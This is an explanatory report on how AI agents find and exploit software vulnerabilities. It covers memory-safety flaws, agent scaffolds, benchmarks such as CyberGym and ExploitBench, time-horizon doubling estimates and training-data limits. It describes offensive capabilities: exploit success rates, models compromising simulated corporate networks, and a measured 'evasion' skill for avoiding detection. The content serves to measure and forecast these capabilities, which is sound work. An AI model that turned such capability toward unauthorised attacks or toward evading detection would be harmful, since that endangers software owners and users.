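# Will AI keep getting better at finding software vulnerabilities, and how can progress still be measured?

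## How AI finds software flaws, and three things that could run out

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner did not allow, such as showing them another person's files or letting them log in without a password. People have searched for these flaws by hand and with automatic tools for decades. More recently they have also used large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, which can read code well enough to spot mistakes. These models got better at finding flaws quickly in 2025 and 2026, and scores on many of the tests that track their progress clustered near the maximum. Some observers now ask whether the improvement is close to its end, and they use the word "saturation" in at least three senses.

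### From flaw to patch

A toy program asks for a user's name and stores it in a buffer, a stretch of memory with room for eight characters. The next cell of memory holds a single letter, Y or N, for whether the user is an administrator. The programmer forgot to check the length of the name. "Margaret" fits, but "Elizabeth" has nine letters, so the final h overwrites the N in the next cell.

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard list of software weaknesses, defines this flaw as writing data before the start or past the end of the intended buffer. It belongs to a family called memory-safety flaws. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which such flaws account for more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

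Discovery happens when somebody notices the missing length check. The flaw is still only a suspicion, since another part of the program might reject long names first. A proof of concept is an input that shows the flaw is real, in this case any nine-letter name. It often crashes the program, but the toy program might keep running with an h where the N was. Researchers therefore compile programs with a sanitizer, which watches risky memory operations and stops the program with a report when one goes wrong.

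The next step is to judge how severe the flaw is. It matters a good deal if the program accepts names from the internet, but hardly at all if only the program's owner uses it. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to gain something. For the toy program, any nine-letter name ending in Y works. The patch is one line that rejects names longer than eight letters. Real patches are often not much bigger. In CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, the median patch changes seven lines in one file.

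CERT/CC, a centre that helps researchers and software vendors deal with new flaws, divides the process a little differently in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Its phases are discovery, reporting to the vendor, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix on the machines that run the software. None of them requires an exploit. Defenders can usually manage without the exploit an attacker needs, though building one sometimes corrects their judgement of a flaw's severity. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, found by a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. A standard protection should have made the flaw unexploitable, and only the attempt to exploit it showed that the protection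 did not apply there.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and a system can be good at only one of them. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found plenty of real flaws in the Firefox browser, but Carlini and colleagues got only two working exploits out of it in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also assesses the two skills separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It finds the public evidence of a leap strong for exploit development but unclear for discovery.

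News reports tend to call these finds zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Anthropic uses the same definition. *Vulnerability Finding*, an essay on the arrival of AI in this work, argues that the label adds nothing to a count of discoveries, because every vulnerability was unknown until somebody found it. Once a flaw is public, it may get a CVE, an entry in the catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Counting CVEs is an easy way to measure progress, but the essay predicts that more and more flaws will stay in private collections and never get an entry.

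### How an agent works through a codebase

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. To search a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, built an early agent with a code browser, a Python interpreter for constructing complex inputs, and a debugger for pausing the program and inspecting its state. When the model reported success, a separate controller checked whether the program really crashed.

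The agent repeatedly reads code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, runs the program to test it, and adjusts. Wang and colleagues include the record of one such run. The agent had a short description of an old flaw in image-reading software, which mishandled one kind of data block when the block was under five bytes long. The agent searched the source for the function named in the description, worked out the layout of the block, and found a sample image in the project's files. It tried to view the raw bytes, but the machine lacked the tool it needed, so it installed the tool and then built a damaged image. That image had no effect, but when the agent added one more byte, the sanitizer reported a read outside a buffer.

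Without a description, the agent also has to decide where to look. For Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate each file in a project by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, from 1 for a file that only defines constants to 5 for one that parses raw data from the internet. They then started many copies of the agent, each on its own file, beginning with the highest ratings, and gave each copy a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. A final copy read every report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention. Human contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic hired the contractors and was evaluating its own product, but the result suggests that the model can do some of the judging as well as the finding.

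Older tools use other methods, such as static analysis and fuzzing. Static analysis examines code without running it; VentureBeat describes CodeQL, a well-known example, as matching code against known patterns. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. OSS-Fuzz, Google's ongoing fuzzing service, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects. Glazunov and Brand credit much of fuzzing's wider adoption to its precision, since each find comes with an input that reproduces the crash. But random inputs rarely trigger a flaw that requires one particular sequence of events. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described a GIF library whose programmers had assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. Finding an input that violates this assumption takes some understanding of the compression method,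 and a fuzzer could run every line of the library without producing one.

Agents also use the older tools. Searching Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, Opus 4.6 first tried fuzzing and then read the code by hand, but neither worked. Next, it went through the project's change history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that needed the same fix but hadn't received it. Google's Big Sleep team, whose project succeeded Glazunov and Brand's, had written in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, in a passage quoted by Willison, that fuzzing was failing to catch this kind of leftover flaw.

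Most of this relies on a crash as proof. A login page that lets anyone in without a password breaks no memory rule, so a sanitizer won't flag it, and somebody has to understand what the page was meant to do. Carlini and colleagues report many such logic flaws but acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work on them. Memory errors in C and C++ programs are therefore by far the easiest part of the subject to measure, and CyberGym covers only those.

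### How evaluators keep score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way. In CyberGym's main task, the agent gets a description of an old flaw and the code from before it was patched, and must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. The second condition prevents credit for triggering a different flaw by accident. The task tests whether the agent can reproduce a known flaw rather than discover a new one. Wang and colleagues also offer a version without the description, in which one 2025 agent reproduced only 3.5% of the target flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) combines the stages. The agent must find a flaw, prove it and patch it, and can retry until it has used up a set amount of money or time.

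Any score depends on the model, its scaffold and its allowance. On one 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with twenty tries and only a prompt, and 0.71 on the first try once Glazunov and Brand gave it tools. The allowance is usually a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). The budget also matters a lot. Wang and colleagues saw OpenAI's GPT-5 go from 7.7% to 22.0% when they let it reason at length.

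Then there is the number of attempts. Evaluators write pass@1 for the share of tasks that a system solves in a single attempt, and pass@k for the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system with a 5% chance on every task reaches 64% in twenty attempts. A system with a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest also has a pass@1 of 5%, but it reaches only 44% in twenty attempts and can never exceed 50%. Companies also report different values of k. In Epoch AI's list of cyber benchmarks, most results are pass@1, but OpenAI reports pass@12 for one of its tests and pass@16 for another, and Anthropic reports pass@8 for one. A high pass@k is also much less useful when nobody can easily tell which attempt worked, as with logic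 flaws.

Outside benchmarks, the natural measure of progress is yield, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities found for a given amount of effort or money. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The whole search cost under $20,000 and produced one serious 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

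### Three meanings of "saturation"

A model learns to find software flaws from examples such as code, write-ups of old vulnerabilities and records of successful searches. Training-data saturation is the point at which more data of a given kind no longer improves a model much. Doubling the examples, with everything else equal, would then hardly change its results on difficult, unfamiliar tasks. If a laboratory has trained a model on half of all public vulnerability reports and then adds the other half, the model might still solve only 40 tasks out of 100. The reports would have stopped helping, even though the test still has 60 unsolved tasks and human researchers still find flaws in the same programs every week. Other data might still help. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which emerged from general improvements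 in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check this, but if it is right, a shortage of security write-ups would not by itself stop progress.

Tests can run out while models keep improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the best models cluster well below that maximum, the paper calls it stagnation, which may come from the models or from noise in the test. The maximum is often under 100% because, as Epoch AI notes, some tasks contain errors that would defeat even a perfect solver.

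A benchmark can run out of room while models keep improving. For example, three successive models might score 93, 95 and 95 on a benchmark of 100 old flaws, five of which have wrong descriptions, but 10, 30 and 55 on a new, harder set. In this example, each model improved by learning from more data than the last, and users still find plenty of flaws in real software. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a real pattern like this, in which later models cluster near the top of the easier tests while an estimate of ability fitted across all the tests keeps rising with release date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the usual remedy, which is to keep building harder tests, as the institute has done since 2023.

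Flaw depletion means that a piece of software has fewer findable vulnerabilities left. It shows when a system finds fewer flaws in one program but, on the same budget, still does as well as ever on programs that nobody has searched. Suppose an agent finds 30 flaws in a small, rarely changed library in one year, four the next year and none the year after, because the maintainers patched them all. In that third year, the newest model, trained on more data, easily beats its predecessor on a hard test and finds dozens of flaws in a neighbouring library.

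Real cases are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview found just one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer tool and one of the most heavily audited codebases. That could mean curl has few flaws left, or that the model can't find the ones that remain. *Vulnerability Finding* points out that most software has never been audited as heavily.

Each of these can happen without the others, so evidence for one does little to settle whether AI will keep getting better at finding vulnerabilities. That depends on whether ability at a fixed budget, on tasks of a fixed difficulty, keeps rising. The budget has to stay fixed because a bigger search finds more even when the model is no better. Published vulnerabilities from large organisations jumped in spring 2026, after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, but the programme also included up to $100 million in credits for running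 it, and Epoch AI could not say how much of the jump the extra spending explained. Difficulty has to stay fixed because the remaining flaws are harder to find once maintainers have patched the easy ones, so a model that only matches last year's count may be better than last year's model. A clean comparison would give two models released a year apart the same tools, token budget and number of attempts on equally hard tasks that neither had met in training, and check whether the newer one finds more.

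## How fast the capability has grown

Test percentages show that models improved but give little idea of how fast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its security tasks by difficulty. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, AISI recorded a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview. These figures don't show which gain was larger, because the tasks differ and moving from 5% to 15% may take a different amount of progress than moving from 45% to 55%. Measuring a rate requires a common scale. AISI uses hours of human work, while Epoch AI infers a scale statistically from scores on many tests.

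### From expert hours to a doubling time

AISI's approach resembles one that METR, a research non-profit, uses for software engineering. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. To find it, evaluators collect tasks of very different lengths and time experts on them, or ask experts to estimate the time. They then run the model on every task and plot its success against the logarithm of the human time. Models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so evaluators fit a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

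p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

AISI concentrates on the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Setting p(t) to 0.8 makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, so the 80% horizon is

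h₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β).

If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If β is 2, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A study that reports 50% horizons therefore gives much longer times than one that reports 80% horizons, even for the same model and tasks.

The last step is to do this for each model that was the best of its time and plot the horizons against release dates. Evaluators fit an exponential curve, which is a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic:

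H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

A horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every D months reaches H₀ × 2^(m/D) after m months. Over a year, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 16 minutes as the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. If that horizon doubled every 8 months, it would reach 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two years. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach 94 minutes after one year and more than nine hours after two.

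### AISI's estimates, and everyone else's

In AISI's tasks, the model has to identify and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained targets, so a success usually involves both finding a weakness and exploiting it. Some tasks involve web applications, and others involve reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) appeared. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

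The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours. On the February trend, the time horizon would take about 26 months to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours. But by May 2026, eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, AISI had a version of Mythos Preview that solved all of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time on these tasks, so this comparison may overstate the speedup somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain the 18-month gap.

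Other groups have produced similar numbers. Peters's *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks, with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. It found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. Peters called it a rough research note, and his later update, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), listed among its limitations that each model got only one attempt at a task. A newer study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten professional security experts. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also recalculated METR's figures for software engineering, a related but broader skill.

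| Source of the estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Cyber | About five years to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
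| METR's data, in AISI | Software engineering | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview |

The two Lyptus rows come from one study and differ mostly because they start from different dates. A doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit, so a shorter estimate than the last one published doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. But the estimates that start in 2024 all fall between four and six months, even though they are based on different tasks and experts.

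They do share a weakness in their method, which is that human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. *Think Fast* (2026) measures the horizons of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Some of its tasks take a person 50 to 270 minutes because they involve reading a long record, which a language model can do easily. Results like these, together with perfect scores on the easiest tests, left GPT-5.5's horizon with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 62 minutes, a range of more than six doublings.

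### What happens at the top of the suite

AISI's estimates are least certain for the newest models. Only six tasks in its suite take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed its token limit. The position of a logistic curve depends on the task length at which successes give way to failures, and these models had hardly any failures. A horizon of 20 hours would fit these results about as well as one of 200 hours.

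AISI calculates its error bars by drawing tasks and runs at random from its own results, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve 1,000 times. This shows how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks in the suite. If a model solved all the long tasks, the long tasks in every redraw are solved too, so the data can't set a firm upper limit on the estimate. This is why the upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are very large.

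The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task is low compared with the up to 100 million that AISI allows on its simulated networks, and AISI thinks even more would help there. The limit exists partly because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. It also gives old and new models the same number of tokens. But recent models gain more than older ones from extra tokens, so the published doubling times probably understate how quickly the best achievable performance has grown.

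The human times may also be wrong, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If every task really took half as long as its label says, all the horizons would halve and the doubling time would stay the same, but errors that grow with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose the ten-minute tasks have correct labels, the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, and the error grows steadily in between. The suite then covers a 24-fold range of difficulty instead of a 48-fold one, and a measured doubling time of 4.7 months should have been about 5.7. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so it can't rule out an error of this size.

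The choice of models matters less. Leaving out any single model puts the doubling time before Mythos Preview between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate of past growth is therefore fairly stable, but small differences compound in forecasts. Over two years, the horizon would grow 58-fold with a doubling time of 4.1 months and 28-fold with one of 5.0 months.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, the cyber version of its Epoch Capabilities Index, does without human times. It combines about fifteen benchmarks by means of item response theory, a method from educational testing that can put candidates who sat different exams on one scale. Each model m has an ability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D, and the expected score is

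s(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a, which differs between benchmarks, describes how sharply the score rises with ability. Nobody sets the abilities or difficulties in advance. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once. A benchmark on which strong models fail comes out as difficult, and a model that does well on difficult benchmarks comes out as able. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that overlap with both. The time-horizon curve is nearly the same equation, with the logarithm of human time in place of the difficulty.

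Suppose a is 1, an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, and a hard one has difficulty 3. A model of ability 3 should score 95% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A model of ability 5 should score 99% and 88%. Someone who had only the easy benchmark would see a four-point gap and might attribute it to chance.

The formula runs up to 100%, so Epoch AI rescales some benchmarks to their practical ceiling, the highest score a perfect system could get. In ExploitGym, for example, models try to turn 898 real vulnerabilities into working exploits, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of exploit required. Epoch AI uses 65%, so a model with 200 successes scores 34% rather than 22%. The exact ceiling is a guess, but Epoch AI reports that any value from 50% upwards gives much the same result.

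The ability scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI expresses a model's lead in months. It fits a straight line to abilities since early 2025 and measures how far ahead of that line a model is. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The 7-month figure is for the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026. An earlier internal version was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some reviewers saw no difference between the two companies' models.

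Most of the lead comes from big jumps on a few tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks, and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 cryptocurrency programs that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview already scored near the maximum on older tests such as Cybench and CyberGym, so an index of only those older tests would have shown a much smaller lead.

A bigger problem with using the index to judge whether AI keeps getting better at *finding* flaws is that it mostly measures exploitation. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a description of the flaw. A few of the others include some discovery. SCONE-Bench gives the model only the program's code, and OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a test of web applications, without giving the model a description or the source code. But these tests combine discovery and exploitation in one score.

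In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test on programs from OSS-Fuzz, in which the model has to find a flaw and then exploit it as far as it can. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved at least a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7%, and its successor Mythos 5 80%. The security company XBOW also tested Mythos Preview and reported that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If Opus 4.6 missed 20 flaws out of 100, Mythos Preview would miss about 12, or 9 with the source code. Discovery improved in these tests, but outsiders can't inspect them, and they cover too few models to estimate a doubling time. The well-measured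 trends are for exploitation, or for tasks that combine it with discovery.

### Since the spring of 2026

Evidence from after May 2026 consists mostly of single results rather than refitted trends. In July, an update to AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing. In September, the security firm Irregular compared OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% for Astra and 85% for Sol on individual challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation. On evasion (avoiding detection), the two were about level, at 52% and 51%. Astra also had no success against fully hardened targets. Progress between the two models was therefore uneven, and the vulnerability research and exploitation challenges were too easy to measure Astra's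 full improvement.

The same thing happened to ExploitBench. In June, it was one of the new tests on which Epoch AI saw a clear gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 100% on it.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. AISI called the rate of progress since April striking and, as quoted in The Jakarta Post, saw "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". It had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports a prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian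 news report, AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them.

AISI has tested more of these models than almost anyone outside the companies, so its judgement deserves some weight. But the result behind that judgement is weaker evidence about speed than it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. The network's difficulty therefore lies somewhere between the older model's ability and that of the newer ones, but a small improvement at the right point could produce the same pattern as a huge one. The test was also somewhat easier than AISI had planned, because a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI could have missed one forecast simply by overestimating how hard its test was, but that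 explains several misses in the same direction within a year less well.

"No evidence of a slowdown" also doesn't mean there was no slowdown. Scores on AISI's suite of timed tasks had been close to the maximum since the spring. Perfect scores on the longest tasks would have hidden either a slowdown or an acceleration in progress between Mythos Preview and the Astra models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, says in *The AI Security Landscape* that recent models' performance is in line with long-term trends and not a sudden jump. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, and they were roughly right. This is decent evidence that general programming skill improved at a predictable pace up to early 2026. It doesn't contradict AISI or Epoch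 AI much, because the break from the trend that they found appeared in April, on security tasks.

### A jump, a new trend or an S-curve

A one-off jump and a permanently faster trend look the same until later models are released. After a one-off jump, the gap between new models and the old trend line stays constant, while under a faster trend it keeps growing. To tell which happened, AISI needs accurate horizons for the models released after April, but its timed tasks are too short to measure them.

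Evidence on general AI capabilities suggests that progress has sped up, at least at one company. METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026 and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports its guess that AI systems account for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise, but he thinks this argument fails once METR's data on Anthropic's unreleased models is included. Anthropic redacted the part of METR's report on possible bottlenecks, which would help most in judging whether the faster rate can last. Security skills could also grow faster or slower than general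 capabilities.

These data can't rule out a slowdown soon, because growth that will eventually level off often looks exponential until quite late. Suppose that horizons double every 4.7 months at first but follow an S-curve that levels off at 100 hours. When the horizon reaches 10 hours, the doubling time is still only about 5.2 months, a change nobody could detect with a handful of models and wide error bars. Fifteen months later, the horizon is 50 hours and the doubling time is 9.4 months. The 100-hour ceiling is arbitrary, and the departures from trend so far have been upwards. Predicting a slowdown would require looking at what drives the growth, such as training data and computing power.

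## Whether training data is running out

The usual argument that a shortage of training data will slow AI's progress at finding vulnerabilities has three premises: models improve by learning from more text and code about security, people have produced only a limited amount of that material, and nothing else can replace it. The argument holds only if all three are true, and the evidence for the second is much stronger than for the other two.

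### Where the skill comes from

Anthropic says Mythos Preview's security skills came from general improvements and not from explicit training, which contradicts the first premise. Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. The account is plausible, because most of the work of finding a flaw isn't specific to security. To spot the missing length check in the toy program, a person has to follow a value through the code, imagine an unusual input and test the guess, just as a programmer does when looking for an ordinary bug.

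General gains can also cause a sudden jump in a specialised skill. If an exploit has 50 steps that all have to work, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds in about 22%. This calculation is too simple because real agents can go back and correct mistakes, but the actual jump was even bigger. On the Firefox test where Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, Mythos Preview produced 181.

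The breadth of the improvement also fits this account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as substantially better than the company's earlier models at software engineering, reasoning, computer use and knowledge work. Extra security data alone is unlikely to have improved all of these.

But Anthropic's claim doesn't rule out security material in the training data. The card lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. The internet has many vulnerability reports, patches and write-ups of old attacks, so Mythos Preview almost certainly learned from a lot of security material, even if nobody at Anthropic chose it for that purpose. Only a comparison with a similar model trained without that material would show how much it mattered.

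When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as the first it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. IT Brief UK also reports the training. Any advantage from it is hard to see from outside. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same time horizon in the Lyptus Research study, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

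Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that security data is the bottleneck in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* They built five web applications with 118 known flaws and had general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, attack them without seeing the source code. The models found 4–8% of the flaws, or 10–19% with professional testing tools. Agents that followed a structured testing procedure for each family of flaws found more than half. They conclude that the models' training data lacks records of complete security tests, including failed attempts and attacks that take several steps.

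The paper comes from developers of specialised security models, two of which appear in its comparison, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Its results also partly undermine the conclusion. The big improvement came from the written procedure, which ran with Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as with the developers' own model. If such procedures can supply what the training data lacked, the shortage matters less.

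Their other test, in which models judged whether each of 150 functions was vulnerable, is better evidence for specialised training. An open model with 80 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was trained further on security records and scored 0.873 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. OpenAI's Codex 5.3, the best general model, scored 0.833. The gap is small for a test of that size, but the specialised model ran on a single graphics processor. Security data can apparently substitute for much general ability, at least on a narrow task.

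### How much human-made material there is

People have worried for years about the supply of human-written text in general. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that AI developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 version of their paper, *Will we run out of data?*, they estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to train on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

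A recent model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi gives a rough idea of how close that point is. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which is unusually detailed, reports that the larger version, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, processed 27 trillion tokens in a text-only training stage and another 3 trillion in a stage that added images, video and sound. The text-only stage is equal to about 9% of the estimated stock. This comparison makes the limit look further away than it is, because much of the remaining text is repetitive or badly written, and other companies may have used far more. Still, Xiaomi trained a model that competes with the leading ones on many tests without coming near the limit.

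Security material is much scarcer than text in general, and the most useful kinds are the scarcest. The CVE catalogue has more than 300,000 entries, but a typical entry has just a short description, the affected product and perhaps a severity score. Many entries link to a patch, which lets a model compare the code before and after the fix. Fewer come with an input that triggers the flaw. Collections that combine the unpatched code, a working build and an automatic check are much smaller.

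| Collection | Size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| CVE catalogue | More than 300,000 entries | Mostly short descriptions |
| OSS-Fuzz, as counted in *MiMo-V2.6* | Tens of thousands of bugs | Confirmed bugs that a program can reproduce |
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | Old code, description, patched version |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws | Flaws in browsers, Linux and other programs, with a test for a working exploit |
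| Dahiya and colleagues | 118 flaws | Five running web applications |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws | Browser flaws, with credit for each of 16 levels of control |

Xiaomi's figure for Google's OSS-Fuzz is higher than the 13,000 vulnerabilities the service has found, presumably because Xiaomi also counts crashes with no security consequences. These crashes are still useful for training, since a model can practise triggering any bug.

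Records of how experts search for vulnerabilities are probably the rarest training data. Published write-ups usually describe the approach that worked and leave out the failed attempts before it, so a model trained only on them gets few examples of someone noticing that a theory is wrong and dropping it.

The stock of public vulnerability data keeps growing, and AI has recently made it grow faster. Epoch AI found that the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Much more material remains private. When Carlini and colleagues announced thousands of serious finds in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic could not publish the details. A company in this position can keep the complete record of each search, including the failures, while its competitors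 wait for a short CVE entry.

### What another doubling is worth

Researchers describe the benefit of more data with a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs of different sizes. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The last term, B/D^β, is the error that comes from limited data.

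Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.28. Doubling the data therefore cuts the last term by about 18%, since 2^(−0.28) is about 0.82. Each further doubling requires twice as much new data as the one before, and the reduction it produces is about 18% smaller. Halving the term takes about 12 times the data.

With their other estimates (E about 1.69 and B about 411), the data term is about 0.071 for 27 trillion tokens. A second 27 trillion would reduce it to 0.059, and the whole 300 trillion to 0.036. These numbers are rough because they extend the equation far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. But they show that additional text becomes less valuable even before developers run out of it. Most of the error that more text could remove is already gone, and under this law the remaining benefit shrinks gradually rather than stopping suddenly.

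The same equation can be used to check the first premise. If a similar law, with the same β, holds for security material, and the public stock grows by 15% a year, the data term would shrink by about 4% a year. A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months, as in AISI's February estimate, grows almost sixfold in a year.

A small cut in error can produce a larger gain on long tasks, but here the gain is still modest. In the 50-step example, cutting the error rate by 4%, from 10% to 9.6%, raises the chance of success by only about a quarter. The growth of human-made security material therefore can't explain much of the recent progress. Either developers found ways to get more out of the existing material, or the improvement came from elsewhere.

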